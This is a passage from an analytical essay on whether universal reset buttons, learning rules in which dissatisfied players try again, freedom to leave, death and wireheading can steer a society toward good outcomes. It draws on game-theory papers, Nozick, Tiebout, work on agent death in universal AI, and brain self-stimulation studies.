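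In a world with resets, the argument gives more reason to expect that the resets will stop than that the outcome will be good. A bargain only has to give each person slightly more than they expect from another run, so if most runs are terrible, people could settle for a very poor world. Forethought also notes that the result of any bargaining depends on what happens if it fails. If everyone has a veto, failure means a reset, which a poor person can cause as easily as a rich one. The rich would therefore have to take the poor seriously. But anyone who can't bear other people living differently would have the same power, and compromise may have little to offer them.

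A bargain among button-holders can also leave out everyone without a button. People slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and Forethought points out that chickens can't organise or speak up for themselves. A button-holder who cares about chickens could press on their behalf, or agree not to press in return for better farms. The chickens' treatment would then depend on how much that person wanted for themselves. Giving chickens buttons would be fairer, but with so many slaughtered daily, every run would be reset within a day.

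### Button-holders as blackmailers

Anyone with a reset button can also threaten to use it unless others give them more. In the models so far, such threats are mostly bluffs. Ana might say that she will reset any run that gives her less than 0.7, but with d = 0.9 another run is worth only 0.36 to her, so she is better off keeping a share of 0.5.

The threat becomes serious if Ana can commit to it, for example with a device that presses the button automatically whenever her share is below 0.7. Ben's best response is then to accept any share above about 0.13, so they need about six runs on average instead of 3.5. Ana's expected value rises from 0.40 to 0.53, and Ben's falls from 0.40 to 0.14. If Ben installs the same device, the two demands add up to 1.4, so no run can meet both and the resets never end, even though the two would have settled without the devices.

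The absence of memory gives some protection against blackmail. An ordinary blackmailer may carry out a threat so that future victims believe the next one, but a reset erases both the victims and the evidence. It would also erase Ana's device, so she would have to build another in every run before the shares came up. Someone who is already vengeful at the starting point doesn't need a device, because each reset would restore the same character.

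The buttons also protect people from other threats. Forethought gives the example of Alice, who threatens to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob, who cares about them, hands over his resources. Forethought considers such threats a serious danger even if people rarely carry them out. If suffering weighs a hundred times as much as happiness, spending 1% of all resources on making things as bad as possible would be enough to make the whole future worse than nothing. With a reset button, Bob could restart the world as soon as Alice began mistreating the animals, so the worst lasting outcome she could force on him would be another run. This works only while Bob can reach his button, so Alice would have a reason to keep him from it.

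When one person can end the world, their neighbours have a strong reason to watch them, lock them up or keep them sedated. Wireheading the people who object may be easier than satisfying them, and it would stop them pressing the button just as well.

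## Learning rules in which dissatisfied players try again

When a dissatisfied person presses a reset button, everyone has to start again. Game theorists have studied a milder process, in which dissatisfied people reset only their own choices. Their results are the strongest support for the idea that dissatisfaction can lead a group to a good outcome, and the people involved need to know very little.

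Each commuter's route affects how long other journeys take, but nobody knows who all the other drivers are, where they are going or how the delays arise. A commuter knows only which way they went and how long it took. Game theorists call a learning rule completely uncoupled if it uses only a player's own past actions and payoffs. Talebi (2013), in *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*, compares the game such a player faces to a black box, in which the player chooses an action and a payoff comes out.

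The usual goal is a Nash equilibrium, where no player would gain by changing their own action while the others keep theirs.

### Four moods

In *Learning by Trial and Error*, Young (2008) proposed a rule in which each player keeps track of a benchmark action (what they normally do), a benchmark payoff (what they expect to get for it), and a mood, which determines how they search.

- A content player repeats the benchmark action, but with a small probability ε tries a different one at random. If the experiment pays more than the benchmark, the player adopts the new action and payoff as benchmarks. Otherwise they go back.
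- A content player who didn't experiment may still get a different payoff because somebody else did. They become hopeful if it rose and watchful if it fell, and in either mood they repeat their usual action once more.
- If a hopeful player's payoff is still up, they become content with the higher benchmark. If a watchful player's payoff is still down, they become discontent. If the payoff has returned to the benchmark, they are content as before.
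- A discontent player tries a random action every round. After each one they may settle for what they have just tried, which becomes the new benchmark.

Moods depend on changes in payoff, so a player can be content with very little. Young mentions a story about a rabbi who told an unhappy peasant to put a goat in his house. The peasant was delighted when the rabbi later let him take it out.

Young proved that if the game has a Nash equilibrium, and the players can affect one another in a way described below, they will be in equilibrium nearly all the time when ε is small enough. Outside equilibrium, some player can find something better with a single experiment. Leaving an equilibrium for good takes at least two experiments at once or in close succession, which is much rarer, so the players stay in equilibrium much longer.

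This rule doesn't favour good equilibria over bad ones. Pradelski and Young (2010), in *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems*, fixed this by changing how likely players are to accept what they find. A discontent player settles for a payoff u with probability ε^F(u), and a content player adopts an experiment that gained Δu with probability ε^G(Δu). F falls as the payoff rises, and G falls as the gain rises. Because ε is less than 1, a smaller exponent means a larger probability, so players are more likely to accept higher payoffs and larger gains.

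### A pub and a lake

Pradelski and Young illustrate their rule with a two-player game. Suppose the players, Ana and Ben, each go to either a pub or a lake every Sunday. If both go to the lake, each gets 50. If both go to the pub, each gets 40. If they go to different places, the one at the pub gets 30 and the one at the lake gets 10. Meeting at the pub and meeting at the lake are both equilibria, because neither person would want to switch alone.

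Suppose Ana and Ben are content at the pub and Ana tries the lake. She gets 10 and would normally return the following week. Ben gets 30 instead of 40 and becomes watchful. If Ana happens to try the lake again instead of returning, Ben becomes discontent and starts choosing at random. When he goes to the lake two weeks in a row, Ana's payoff at the pub stays low and she becomes discontent too. They then both search until they settle somewhere.

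The resistance of a change is the power of ε to which its probability is proportional when ε is small. A change that needs two experiments has a probability proportional to ε², so its resistance is 2. Pradelski and Young use F(u) = 0.1 − 0.001u and G(Δu) = 0.5 − 0.01Δu, which give these values:

| From | To | What has to happen | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the pub | Both discontent | One tries the lake two weeks running | 2 |
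| Both at the lake | Both discontent | One tries the pub two weeks running | 2 |
| One at each | Both at the pub | The one at the lake tries the pub and stays | 1.20 |
| One at each | Both at the lake | The one at the pub tries the lake and stays | 1.30 |
| Both discontent | Both at the lake | Both pick the lake and settle | 0.10 |
| Both discontent | Both at the pub | Both pick the pub and settle | 0.12 |
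| Both discontent | One at each | They pick different places and settle | 0.16 |

A state is stochastically stable if the share of time the process spends there doesn't shrink to zero as ε does. These are the states with the smallest total resistance. To calculate a state's total, we choose one way out of every other state so that all the routes lead to the state being tested, and we make these choices so that the sum of the resistances is as small as possible. For the lake, the routes with the least total resistance go from each of the two split arrangements to the pub (1.20 each), from the pub to discontent (2) and from discontent to the lake (0.10), for a total of 4.50. The total is 4.52 for the pub and above 5 for the other states, so the lake is the only stochastically stable state.

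The pub and the lake are equally hard to leave, but people spend more time at the lake in the long run because discontent people settle there slightly more easily. This is much like the long-run formula for resets, in which a world's share of time depends on how often it comes up and how long it lasts. Many other models of learning lead to the pub, which is the safer choice for someone with no idea what the other person will do, since they would expect 35 at the pub and 30 at the lake.

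### What the rules favour

Pradelski and Young proved a result for any number of players n, assuming that F and G are decreasing linear functions, with F always between 0 and 1/(2n) and G between 0 and 1/2. If the game has a Nash equilibrium, every stochastically stable state is an equilibrium with the highest total payoff of any equilibrium. If it has none, the stochastically stable states maximise total payoff minus instability, each multiplied by a weight that depends on the slopes of F and G. Instability is the most that any player could gain by moving alone.

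The second case can turn out badly. In another of their examples, the four possible arrangements have total payoffs of 60, 47, 40 and 30, and the most anyone could gain by moving is 10, 6, 10 and 3 respectively. If total payoff and instability have equal weight, the process favours the arrangement worth 60. If instability counts more than about 5.7 times as much as total payoff, it favours the one worth 30, because nobody there could gain more than 3 by moving.

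Even the best equilibrium can be worse for everyone than another outcome. Suppose Ana and Ben share a flat. Each would rather not clean, whatever the other does, but both prefer a clean flat to a dirty one. The only equilibrium is a dirty flat, so Pradelski and Young's rule leads there.

Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, avoid this with a rule in which players have only two moods, content and discontent. Experiments are much rarer, and any change in a player's payoff, up or down, usually makes them discontent. If Ana stops cleaning, she and Ben are both likely to become discontent and start searching again. One experiment is enough to upset any arrangement, so arrangements differ mainly in how readily people settle for them. Marden and colleagues proved that the stable states are exactly those with the highest total payoff, whether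 or not they are equilibria. They had wind farms in mind, where each turbine affects the wind that reaches the others in ways engineers don't fully understand.

In both rules, players keep experimenting even when they already have the best possible payoff. Taupin, Leturc and Le Martret (2025), in *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games*, removed this flaw from Pradelski and Young's rule. They put payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, and a content player whose benchmark is 1 never experiments. If some arrangement gives everyone a payoff of 1, it becomes an absorbing state, and the players reach such an arrangement with probability 1, even if ε isn't tiny. If none exists, the process behaves much as it does under the older rule.

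Settling permanently is a stronger guarantee than the others, which cover only where players spend most of their time. Pradelski and Young cite a proof that no completely uncoupled rule with a finite memory can make players settle permanently on a Nash equilibrium in every game that has one. Taupin and colleagues' players do settle permanently in some games because they can recognise the highest possible payoff when they receive it, which real people can seldom do.

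### Why everyone must be able to affect someone else

These results all assume that the game is interdependent. This means that, whatever the players are currently doing, any group that leaves somebody out can change the payoff of at least one outsider by changing its own actions. Traffic satisfies this condition, because drivers can always switch to a road that somebody else is using. So does any game in which no two outcomes give any player the same payoff.

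The proofs need this condition because discontent has to spread. Suppose Ben is discontent and everybody else is content. Some action of his changes somebody's payoff, say Ana's, and he can repeat it for two rounds. If her payoff falls, she becomes discontent. If it rises, she gets used to the higher payoff, then becomes discontent when Ben goes back to what he did before. Ana and Ben together can make a third person discontent, and so on until everyone is. Ben's random choices will eventually produce this sequence without any planning.

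One person's discontent can therefore reopen everybody's choices, like a reset button. But it works only through its effects on other people, so it can't move somebody whom nobody else can affect. Suppose Carl finds an action that suits him perfectly but harms Ana and Ben, who have no way to affect him. Taupin and colleagues point out that a rule of this kind can get the group out of such a trap only if it sometimes makes players leave a situation that seems ideal to them.

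### Adding a wire

Suppose every player has one more action, a wire, which gives its user the maximum payoff of 1 whatever anyone else does. This is a crude model of wireheading. What follows applies the rules above to this case, which the theorems don't cover.

Once Ana is on the wire, the game is no longer interdependent, because the other players can't change her payoff, even by acting together.

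She also stays on the wire for good. Under Taupin and colleagues' rules, a content player whose benchmark is 1 always repeats the benchmark action. She would become watchful only if her payoff fell, and the wire's payoff never does. It can't rise above 1 either, so she never becomes hopeful, and no other rule applies to her. She could have found the wire by experimenting while content or by choosing at random while discontent, and in either case she might have kept it.

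The older rules of Young and of Pradelski and Young have the same effect. Their players would still experiment while on the wire, but they would always go back because nothing else gives a higher payoff. Marden and colleagues' rule is a partial exception. Under it, an unsuccessful experiment usually leaves a player discontent, so Ana would sometimes come off the wire and search at random. But she would be more likely to settle on the wire than on anything with a lower payoff, so if experiments are rare enough, she would still spend nearly all her time on it.

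If every player has a wire, players who follow Taupin and colleagues' rule are still certain to end up in an arrangement that gives everybody the maximum payoff, even though the game is no longer interdependent. Anyone with less than the maximum has some chance of finding their wire, and nobody ever leaves it. But the guarantee is less attractive, because everyone in that arrangement may be on a wire.

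Both players ending up on a wire may even be the likely result. Rescale the payoffs so that the shared lake is worth 1, and let Ana and Ben choose between the pub, the lake and staying at home on a wire, which also gives 1. Suppose both start out discontent and choose at random each week, always settling for a payoff of 1 and practically never for less. Each week, there is a one-in-nine chance that both choose the lake and stay there. There is a five-in-nine chance that at least one chooses the wire and stays on it, and then the other can get 1 only from a wire and ends up on one too. Otherwise, they search again. They therefore have a one-in-six chance of ending up at the lake rather than on wires.

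When ten people must all choose the lake in the same week to get the maximum, the chance falls to about one in 58,000. One person on a wire rules out the maximum for that week.

A wire can also break up a good arrangement that people have already reached. If the lake is worth slightly less than 1, it stops being an equilibrium once there is a wire, because either person could gain by switching. Suppose Ana and Ben each experiment in 1% of weeks. Without wires, one of them tries the pub twice running after about 5,000 weeks on average. With wires, half of their experiments use the wire, so one of them tries it after about 100 weeks on average. If the lake is worth exactly 1, neither experiments, so they never find out what the wire is like.

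If only Ana has a wire, Ben loses her company and cannot get her back. The most he can get alone is 30, at the pub, compared with the 50 he had at the lake. He eventually settles for some option, and the process looks calm because nobody is discontent. A reset button would have let him undo Ana's choice.

### How long it takes

These theorems give little information about speed, and the lake example suggests that learning can be very slow. The totals for the lake and the pub, 4.50 and 4.52, differ by only 0.02, so the lake's advantage grows roughly as ε^−0.02. For Ana and Ben to spend ten times as long at the lake as at the pub, ε would have to be about 10⁻⁵⁰.

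A steeper F would help, but Pradelski and Young's conditions keep the difference below 0.125 in this game. Even at that limit, ε would have to be about 10⁻⁸. The couple would then stay at the pub for roughly a hundred trillion years before they became discontented and had a chance to end up at the lake.

Pradelski and Young acknowledge results showing that the time uncoupled rules need to reach an equilibrium, or even an efficient outcome, can grow exponentially with the size of the game. They suggest that players who experiment more often might come close to an equilibrium quite quickly in some games, but leave this as an open question.

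If some arrangement gives everyone the maximum, the players can stop as soon as they reach it, but finding it can take a long time. When thirty discontent players each have two options and only one combination gives everyone the maximum, they need about a billion rounds on average to find it if nobody settles for less, as in the earlier example of thirty yes-or-no choices. The search is faster if some players can get the maximum and settle before the rest do.

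Another approach is to let ε shrink over time, so that players experiment a lot at first and less later. Taupin and colleagues show that, if no arrangement gives everyone the maximum, the process is sure to concentrate on the best states only if ε falls no faster than a power of the number of rounds. They describe the resulting speed as "not very fast in practice". They add that a faster decline might work better in practice but would lose the guarantee.

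Random payoffs slow learning further, because a player can't tell bad luck from a change in what others are doing. Taupin and colleagues have a version for random payoffs in which each player repeats an action many times and judges it by its average payoff. If players sort payoffs into bands a tenth of the scale wide and ε is 1%, the general condition for their theorem requires 231 repetitions before each decision, which would take Ana and Ben more than four years of Sundays. With bands a hundredth of the scale wide, it requires about 23,000 repetitions, which would take them more than 400 years.

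Pradelski and Young say that they didn't intend their rule to describe human behaviour, and that an engineer can build it into a machine. But in the abstract of a talk, *Learning by trial and error*, Young reports that laboratory experiments support the basic features of such rules. The subjects knew nothing about the game and couldn't see what anyone else did.

### What is different about a world

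Players in these models give up much less than people in a world that resets. When Ben becomes discontent, he changes only where he goes on Sunday. Others keep what they have unless his search disturbs them, and a successful experiment becomes the starting point for the next one. A whole group can improve step by step this way without starting over.

The game also never changes. The same combination of actions always gives the same payoffs, or the same average payoffs if there is luck, and a bad experiment wastes only one round. No action can destroy the lake, kill the other players, or stop them from searching. The proofs assume that discontent players can still try every action that was available at the start. Someone who experiments with a dangerous AI may not get another round, so a world would need resets in the cases these rules don't cover.

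The models also use payoffs to measure what is good, and they compare payoffs between people. Pradelski and Young note that scaling up one player's payoffs gives that player more weight in the total that the process maximises. If Ben's payoffs were all ten times as large as Ana's for the same pleasures, the process would largely serve Ben. Measured by payoffs, nothing is better than a wire. The rules work the same way whether a payoff of 1 comes from a wire or from a day at the lake with a friend. Whether the people concerned would distinguish between the two is a question about endorsement.

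Finally, the players are the same people in every round. However discontent Ben is, he can't leave the game, and he can't die.

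## Leaving or dying instead of resetting the world

Outside these models, unhappy people can often leave a job, a marriage or a country, and people die. Leaving or dying removes one person while the world continues, whereas a reset replaces the world for everybody. The 2022 conjecture, in which everyone has the power of "death or reset", seems to make death and resets interchangeable.

Suppose 100 people live on an island. Sixty are content and rate their lives 8 out of 10, and forty are miserable and rate theirs 2. If the forty leave, the average rises from 5.6 to 8 and everyone who remains is content, but nobody on the island is better off than before. Leaving selects which people remain in a world, rather than selecting among worlds as resets do.

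Resets can also end because people leave. Suppose everyone on the island has a reset button, and each miserable person eventually either presses it or leaves. If each is nine times as likely to leave as to press, there is about a 1.5% chance that all forty leave without anyone pressing. If each is 99 times as likely to leave, the chance is about 67%. A world that is easy to leave can therefore last even if everyone has a reset button, because the people who would have pressed it have left.

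Whether this is a bad result depends on what happened to the forty. If they reached another island and rate their lives there at 8, they got what they wanted from a reset, and the sixty lost nothing. If they died or ended up somewhere just as bad, only the island's average improved.

### A choice of worlds

The philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), based his account of the ideal society on people's freedom to leave. In his thought experiment, you imagine any world you would like to live in, with any inhabitants you like, and it comes into being. Everyone in it has the same power, so they can stay with you or move to a world they have imagined themselves. If enough of them leave, you may want to imagine a different world, and the process repeats.

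A world is stable if none of its members can imagine another that they would rather live in and that would keep its own members under the same rule. Without the last condition, almost nothing would be stable. Ana can easily imagine a palace with a hundred devoted servants, but the servants would imagine somewhere better and she would soon have the palace to herself. (She also can't be allowed to imagine servants who by definition want nothing else, or the exercise would be trivial.)

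Nozick argues that each member of a stable world receives what their presence is worth to the rest. Suppose Ana's singing is worth 10 to the other members of a choir. If she demands 12, they would be better off in a copy of the choir without her. If they offer her 7, another choir that would gain just as much from her can offer 8, and the bidding goes on until she gets about 10. The argument works well when there are many choirs and nobody is indispensable. It fails for three musicians whose music is worth 30 when they all play and nothing when one is missing. Each is worth 30 to the other two, but there is only 30 to divide among all three.

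Because people want different things, the process leads to many stable worlds. The nearest equivalent on Earth is a framework in which people can found, join and leave communities, under a minimal state that protects them from force, theft and fraud. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) calls this a sort of meta-utopia. A community inside it can be as strict or strange as its members like, as long as they are free to leave.

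Nozick contrasts designing a good society, which means working out what the best one would be and building it, with filtering, which means starting with many attempts and eliminating the failures. Filtering suits people who don't know exactly what they are looking for. Nozick remarks that evolution would be a suitable method of creation for a modest god who wasn't sure what sort of creature to make. In his framework, people filter by leaving communities they dislike and copying or improving the ones that work.

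Resetting is also a filter, but it tests one world at a time, and everybody has to accept the same one. Suppose each kind of society has a one-in-ten chance of suiting any given person, independently of whom else it suits. If each run contains one society, it takes about 10¹⁰⁰ runs on average to find one that suits 100 people. If a single run contains 100 different societies and people can move freely among them, the chance that all 100 people find one that suits them is 99.7%. With 300 societies and eight billion people, the chance that somebody doesn't find one is only about one in 6,700. These figures assume that how much people like a society doesn't depend on who else joins it, which is often false. Still, letting people live apart could remove much of the deadlock that a universal veto creates.

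This filter is weak because it tests only whether people stay. Nozick acknowledges that in real communities, unlike imagined worlds, moving takes money, finding out about other places takes effort, and a community might keep its members ignorant of the alternatives. Children are the hardest case. Somebody who grows up in a closed sect may be unable to imagine a different life, or may have learned to want only what the sect offers, and the sect's stability is then poor evidence that it is a good community.

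Critics also object to paying people what their presence is worth to others. A severely ill person may have little to offer that a community would bid for, and a minimal state can't tax anyone to help. A defender can answer that generous people may found communities that care for the sick and require every member to contribute. But richer members can leave such a community to avoid paying, and people who need care will have a strong reason to join it.

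People who never move can suffer as well. Muldoon (2021) argues that political systems with many separate centres of decision can seriously harm third parties. These systems try to let everyone get what they want instead of having a majority win, and their supporters often present them as harmless on the grounds that they affect only those who choose to join a club or move. Muldoon suggests ways to reduce the harm while keeping some of the benefits.

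### Moving between towns

The economist Charles Tiebout proposed a more down-to-earth version of the same idea in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). He wanted to know how a government could learn how much people value the things they share, such as parks and policing. If it asks them, they have a reason to understate their wishes and let others pay. Tiebout observed that people can't hide their wishes so easily when they choose whether to stay in a town or move to another. A family with children may pick a town that spends heavily on schools, and a golfer may pick one with a municipal course.

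His model makes strong assumptions. People move freely, know what every town offers and have many towns to choose from. They live on dividends, so they don't have to live near a job. One town's actions don't affect its neighbours. Each town has an ideal size, at which its services cost least per resident, and towns below that size try to attract newcomers.

A town has an ideal size because some resource in it is fixed. In Tiebout's example, residents want enough beach that a population of 13,000 needs 500 yards. A town with 600 yards can't take twice as many people and still have enough beach for everyone, so some who would have liked to live there must settle for their next choice.

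Tiebout then considers what happens when moving is a burden. Suppose lifeguards win higher wages, and taxes rise in every town with a beach. Residents who rarely swim must decide whether the tax they would save elsewhere is worth the trouble of moving. The more trouble it is, the less their choice of town reflects their wishes. If Ana rates her own town at 4 and another at 7, but the trouble of moving outweighs any gain of less than 5 points, she stays. An observer can conclude only that she knows of no town she rates more than 5 points above her own.

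People may also stay because all the towns are alike. Suppose two towns each have 60 swimmers and 40 readers, and each votes every year on whether to fund a pool or a library. Both always fund a pool, so the 80 readers go without a library, and none of them can gain by moving. Now suppose a political upset leads one town to fund a library for a year. Readers from the other town move in, and its own swimmers move out. One town then has 120 swimmers and the other has 80 readers. After that, each town votes for what all its residents want.

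*Political Institutions and Sorting in a Tiebout Model* (Kollman, Miller and Page, 1997) uses a computer simulation to study how politics affects this kind of sorting. The simulated citizens vote for parties, and they move to another town if they expect its policies to suit them better. Parties adjust their programmes to win votes. Under some political systems, policy becomes less stable the more citizens differ. In the simulation, these systems do relatively poorly with only one town but relatively well with several.

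They explain this by comparing it to simulated annealing, a search method in which a computer sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre one, and does so less often as the search goes on. Unstable politics similarly leads people to leave badly sorted towns. As like-minded people gather, they disagree less, so policy settles down and they have less reason to move. The instability therefore decreases without anyone choosing a schedule for it, unlike in the learning rules where experiments become rarer over time.

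The finding may be fragile. Seagren (2015) reproduced the simulation in *A Replication and Analysis of Tiebout Competition Using an Agent-Based Computational Model* and varied what the voters wanted. The results for a single town held up well, while those for several towns were more sensitive to the change. Instability therefore seems able to improve sorting, but these results don't establish that it usually does.

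Sorting can also hurt those who stay behind. In *Institutions and Sorting in a Model of Metropolitan Fragmentation*, Penn (2004) simulated 100 people with random incomes who all start in one city on a ten-by-ten grid. Residents pay for public services through an income tax. The computer proposes a random split of the city in two, and the residents vote on it. If it passes, people may swap homes across the new border as long as neither ends up worse off. This repeats until no further split can pass and nobody wants to swap. Penn found that splits almost always reduced total welfare, and concluded that a wider choice of towns can leave a majority worse off.

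The main reason is that poorer residents benefit from having rich neighbours to share the bill. Under one tax rule Penn describes, each person's share is proportional to the square of their income. Suppose five residents of a small town earn nine times as much as the other five. Each poorer resident then pays about 0.24% of the cost of a park. If the richer five leave, each poorer resident pays 20% for the same park, or 82 times as much.

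Penn's real-world example is Los Angeles County, where the number of municipalities rose from 45 in 1954 to 88 in 1991. Arcadia cut its property tax rates and still collected more per resident, because wealthy newcomers pushed up property values. Compton kept policies that favoured poorer residents, and its tax base shrank while their needs grew. The island example therefore made leaving look too good, because it assumed that the sixty who stayed would be no worse off.

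### Death and the position of zero

Someone who moves to another town can compare life in the two places, but someone who dies has no second life to compare with the first. Weighing death against going on living therefore requires a zero point, the level at which a life has neither positive nor negative value.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows how much can depend on this zero for an idealised artificial agent that only maximises its expected total reward. Martin, Everitt and Hutter define death as receiving no further observations and taking no further actions. They prove that, for such an agent, death is equivalent to entering a state that gives zero reward forever.

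For example, suppose the agent can do dull work for ten years at a reward of 3 a year, do interesting work for ten years at 5 a year, or cease to exist now. The totals are 30, 50 and 0, so it chooses the interesting work. Subtracting 10 from every yearly reward changes the totals to −70, −50 and 0. The interesting work still scores higher than the dull work, but ceasing to exist now scores highest.

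Martin and colleagues prove this in general for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and the agent can still expect some, it avoids certain death. If all rewards are negative, it seeks death whenever it can. Adding a constant to every reward normally makes no difference to such an agent, because every option gains or loses equally. It matters here because death's value stays at zero while everything else shifts. A designer could restore the original choice by giving death an explicit reward and shifting that by the same constant. The agent's choice therefore depends partly on where somebody happened to set zero on the reward scale, and we can't infer from it whether the agent's existence is good or bad.

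A reset avoids this problem for someone who would also live through the next run. If Ana compares ten years in this world with ten years in another, subtracting 10 from the value of each year lowers both totals by 100 and doesn't change her choice. But people born after the starting point would probably never exist in the next run. For them, a reset is much more like an exit, so the position of zero matters again.

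Martin and colleagues don't expect every agent to behave like this. Their agents are mathematical ideals that no computer could run exactly. People don't have a known reward scale, let alone one with a known zero point.

Another of their theorems concerns an agent that doesn't know how dangerous its world is. As long as it survives real risks, it becomes more confident that it is safe, even if it isn't. Suppose it starts out thinking it is equally likely to be in a safe world or in one where it has a 10% chance of dying each year. After twenty years, it gives the dangerous world a probability of about 11%, and after fifty years about 0.5%. Only its own death could have corrected it, and it can't learn from that. People who remain on the island can make a related mistake. As the miserable ones leave or die, the others hear fewer complaints each year and may conclude that the island is a happy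 place.

### What having the option does

A person considering an exit also lives among others who know that it exists. In *Against the Right to Die*, the philosopher J. David Velleman (1992) argues that a legal right to euthanasia would harm some patients even if no patient ever chose it by mistake.

He compares the option to die to a dinner invitation. Once you are invited, you can accept or refuse, but you can no longer be absent from the host's table without having chosen to be. In the same way, a patient with a formal option to die can no longer stay alive by default. Other people will see the patient's survival as a choice and may expect reasons for it. A patient who is ill and dependent may badly need their company and respect, and may fear losing both if the reasons don't convince them. The offer can then worsen a life that was worth living before.

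A later version of *Against the Right to Die* draws a parallel with duelling. In a culture obsessed with honour, a man might have good reason to fight because declining would disgrace him. If nobody could duel, not fighting would bring no disgrace, and most of the reasons for fighting would disappear.

Velleman objects to giving every patient a right to choose death directly, rather than to permitting doctors to help, so his claim is narrower than the title suggests. He believes that death can sometimes be a benefit, that some patients are morally entitled to help in dying, and that some would rightly welcome the choice. He doesn't claim to have settled the question of policy.

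If he is right, neither leaving nor staying reliably shows what a person thinks of their life. Someone may leave a life they value because they think others resent looking after them. A reset button could have a similar but milder effect. Before she had a button, Ana could be unhappy without anyone asking what she meant to do about it, but now her neighbours can treat each day she doesn't press it as consent.

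### What staying alive reveals

Even if nobody felt any such pressure and everyone in a run chose to go on living, that wouldn't show that their lives are good. The philosopher David Benatar distinguishes a life worth starting from a life worth continuing. Trifan, who follows him on this point, explains that a condition may be bad enough to make a life not worth starting without being bad enough to make it worth ending. Similarly, people sometimes sit through a play they wouldn't have bought a ticket for had they known what it was like. The difference between the two standards is much greater for a life, because a living person has plans and attachments to lose, while somebody who was never conceived loses nothing.

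Benatar believes that no human life is worth starting. Most philosophers reject this, but one can accept his distinction without sharing that view. Some critics think his view implies that death would be better than going on. Benatar denies this because death deprives people of the good things in life and because it annihilates them. Leak (2026) examines both reasons in *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?* and describes the question as unresolved.

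The distinction between a life worth starting and a life worth continuing matters for the conjecture because every life in a world could be worth continuing but not worth starting. Suppose, on some scale, that a life is worth starting above 5 and worth continuing above 2. If everyone in a world were at 3, nobody would have a reason to die, even though none of their lives was worth starting.

Many people also stay alive for reasons that have little to do with how satisfied they are. They may fear death or believe it would be wrong to choose it. A father who finds his life wretched may go on because his daughter needs him. Others expect things to improve, and they are often right, since even a strong wish to die frequently passes. Most unhappy people never see death as an answer to their unhappiness.

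Staying alive is weak evidence that a person is content. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of people are content and 40% are unhappy, and that all the content people and 99% of the unhappy ones survive the year. Learning that someone survived then raises the probability that they are content from 60% to about 60.2%. If the unhappy people could instead move to a better island, and half of them did so within the year, learning that someone had stayed would raise it to 75%. Staying is good evidence of satisfaction only when dissatisfied people would probably have left, and they very rarely leave by dying.

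## Wireheading as a place where resets stop

Wireheading may also keep people from ever asking for a reset. The word comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to send current through a wire into their own brains, but a drug, an altered gene or a piece of software might have the same effect.

Suppose a wire keeps Ana feeling as good as she can feel. She couldn't feel better in any other run, so wanting to feel better gives her no reason to press the reset button. She could still press it on principle, perhaps because she thinks happiness from a wire is worthless, or because Ben is miserable. But if the wire is strong enough, she might be too absorbed in the feeling to consider such reasons.

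### Rats with a lever

James Olds, then at McGill University, noticed the effect by chance while giving a rat quarter-second bursts of current as it wandered an open space. The rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last burst, as the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999) recounts.

In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, Olds and Milner (1954) let rats control the current themselves. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the rats had three hours over two days with a lever that switched on the current and half an hour with the lever disconnected. Olds and Milner counted the current as rewarding if the rats pressed more while the lever worked. Rats pressed steadily for current in the septal area, near the middle of the brain. At some other sites they did everything they could to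 avoid it, and at many it made no difference.

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports how often rats pressed a pedal in the experiments that followed. When the pedal delivered no current, a rat pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, mostly because the pedal was in front of the only opening, and five times an hour or less after that. With a rewarding current, it pressed at least 200 times in the first hour. At the best brain sites, the rate reached 7,000 presses an hour.

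Such sites were easy to find. Olds's group placed 76 electrodes, trying to sample the middle and front of the brain at random. The rats pressed for more current at 36 of them and avoided it at only 11.

To measure how much the rats wanted brain stimulation, Olds's group let them press one lever three times, then made them cross an electrified grid to reach another. Well-fed rats crossing the grid for brain stimulation tolerated far more painful foot shocks than rats crossing it for food after a day without eating.

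Some rats never seemed to have enough. One with an electrode in the hypothalamus, a region that helps to control hunger and sex, pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then carried on at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward did get enough. One pressed 1,000 times a day when it had one hour, and still only 1,000 times when it had all 24. People with a wire like this would spend much of the day off it and could notice that something was wrong with the world. Their reset rate would fall close to zero only if they never tired of the wire.

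The rats in the pressing experiments also had very little else to do in their bare boxes. The results show that the urge to press for brain stimulation can be stronger than hunger, but they are weaker evidence about how a person with friends and work would behave.

### The few people who had a button

In New Orleans, the psychiatrist Robert Heath gave a handful of patients buttons to stimulate their own brains. One of them, a 24-year-old man known as B-19, pressed his about 1,500 times in a three-hour session, or once every seven seconds, according to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*. B-19 felt pleasure, alertness and warmth, Heath reported, and protested vigorously when the session ended. Heath was treating him for depression and also trying to "cure" him of being gay. The BBC's *The science of addiction* calls the experiment shabby and shameful.

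*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. She began to stimulate herself compulsively, which gave her erotic sensations but also weakened and numbed the left side of her body. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes what appears to be a fuller account of the same patient. At her worst, she used the device all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the finger that turned the dial, and she tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged someone to limit her access to it, but she always demanded it back soon after.

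If she had had a reset button, she might well have pressed it during one of those intervals. So even a compulsion this severe doesn't necessarily reduce the reset rate to zero.

The cases are too few to show how a healthy person would respond, and all involve patients who were already ill. The essay *Wireheading Done Right*, which defends a form of wireheading, claims that people feel compelled to press when they are suffering but can hold off when they already feel good. If that's correct, a wire appeals most to the people who would otherwise have asked for a reset.

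### Wanting without liking

B-19 may not have enjoyed himself as much as his pressing suggests. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "wanting", the pull towards something, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* quotes Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson, who trace wanting to large, robust brain systems that use dopamine, and liking to smaller, more fragile systems that don't depend on it.

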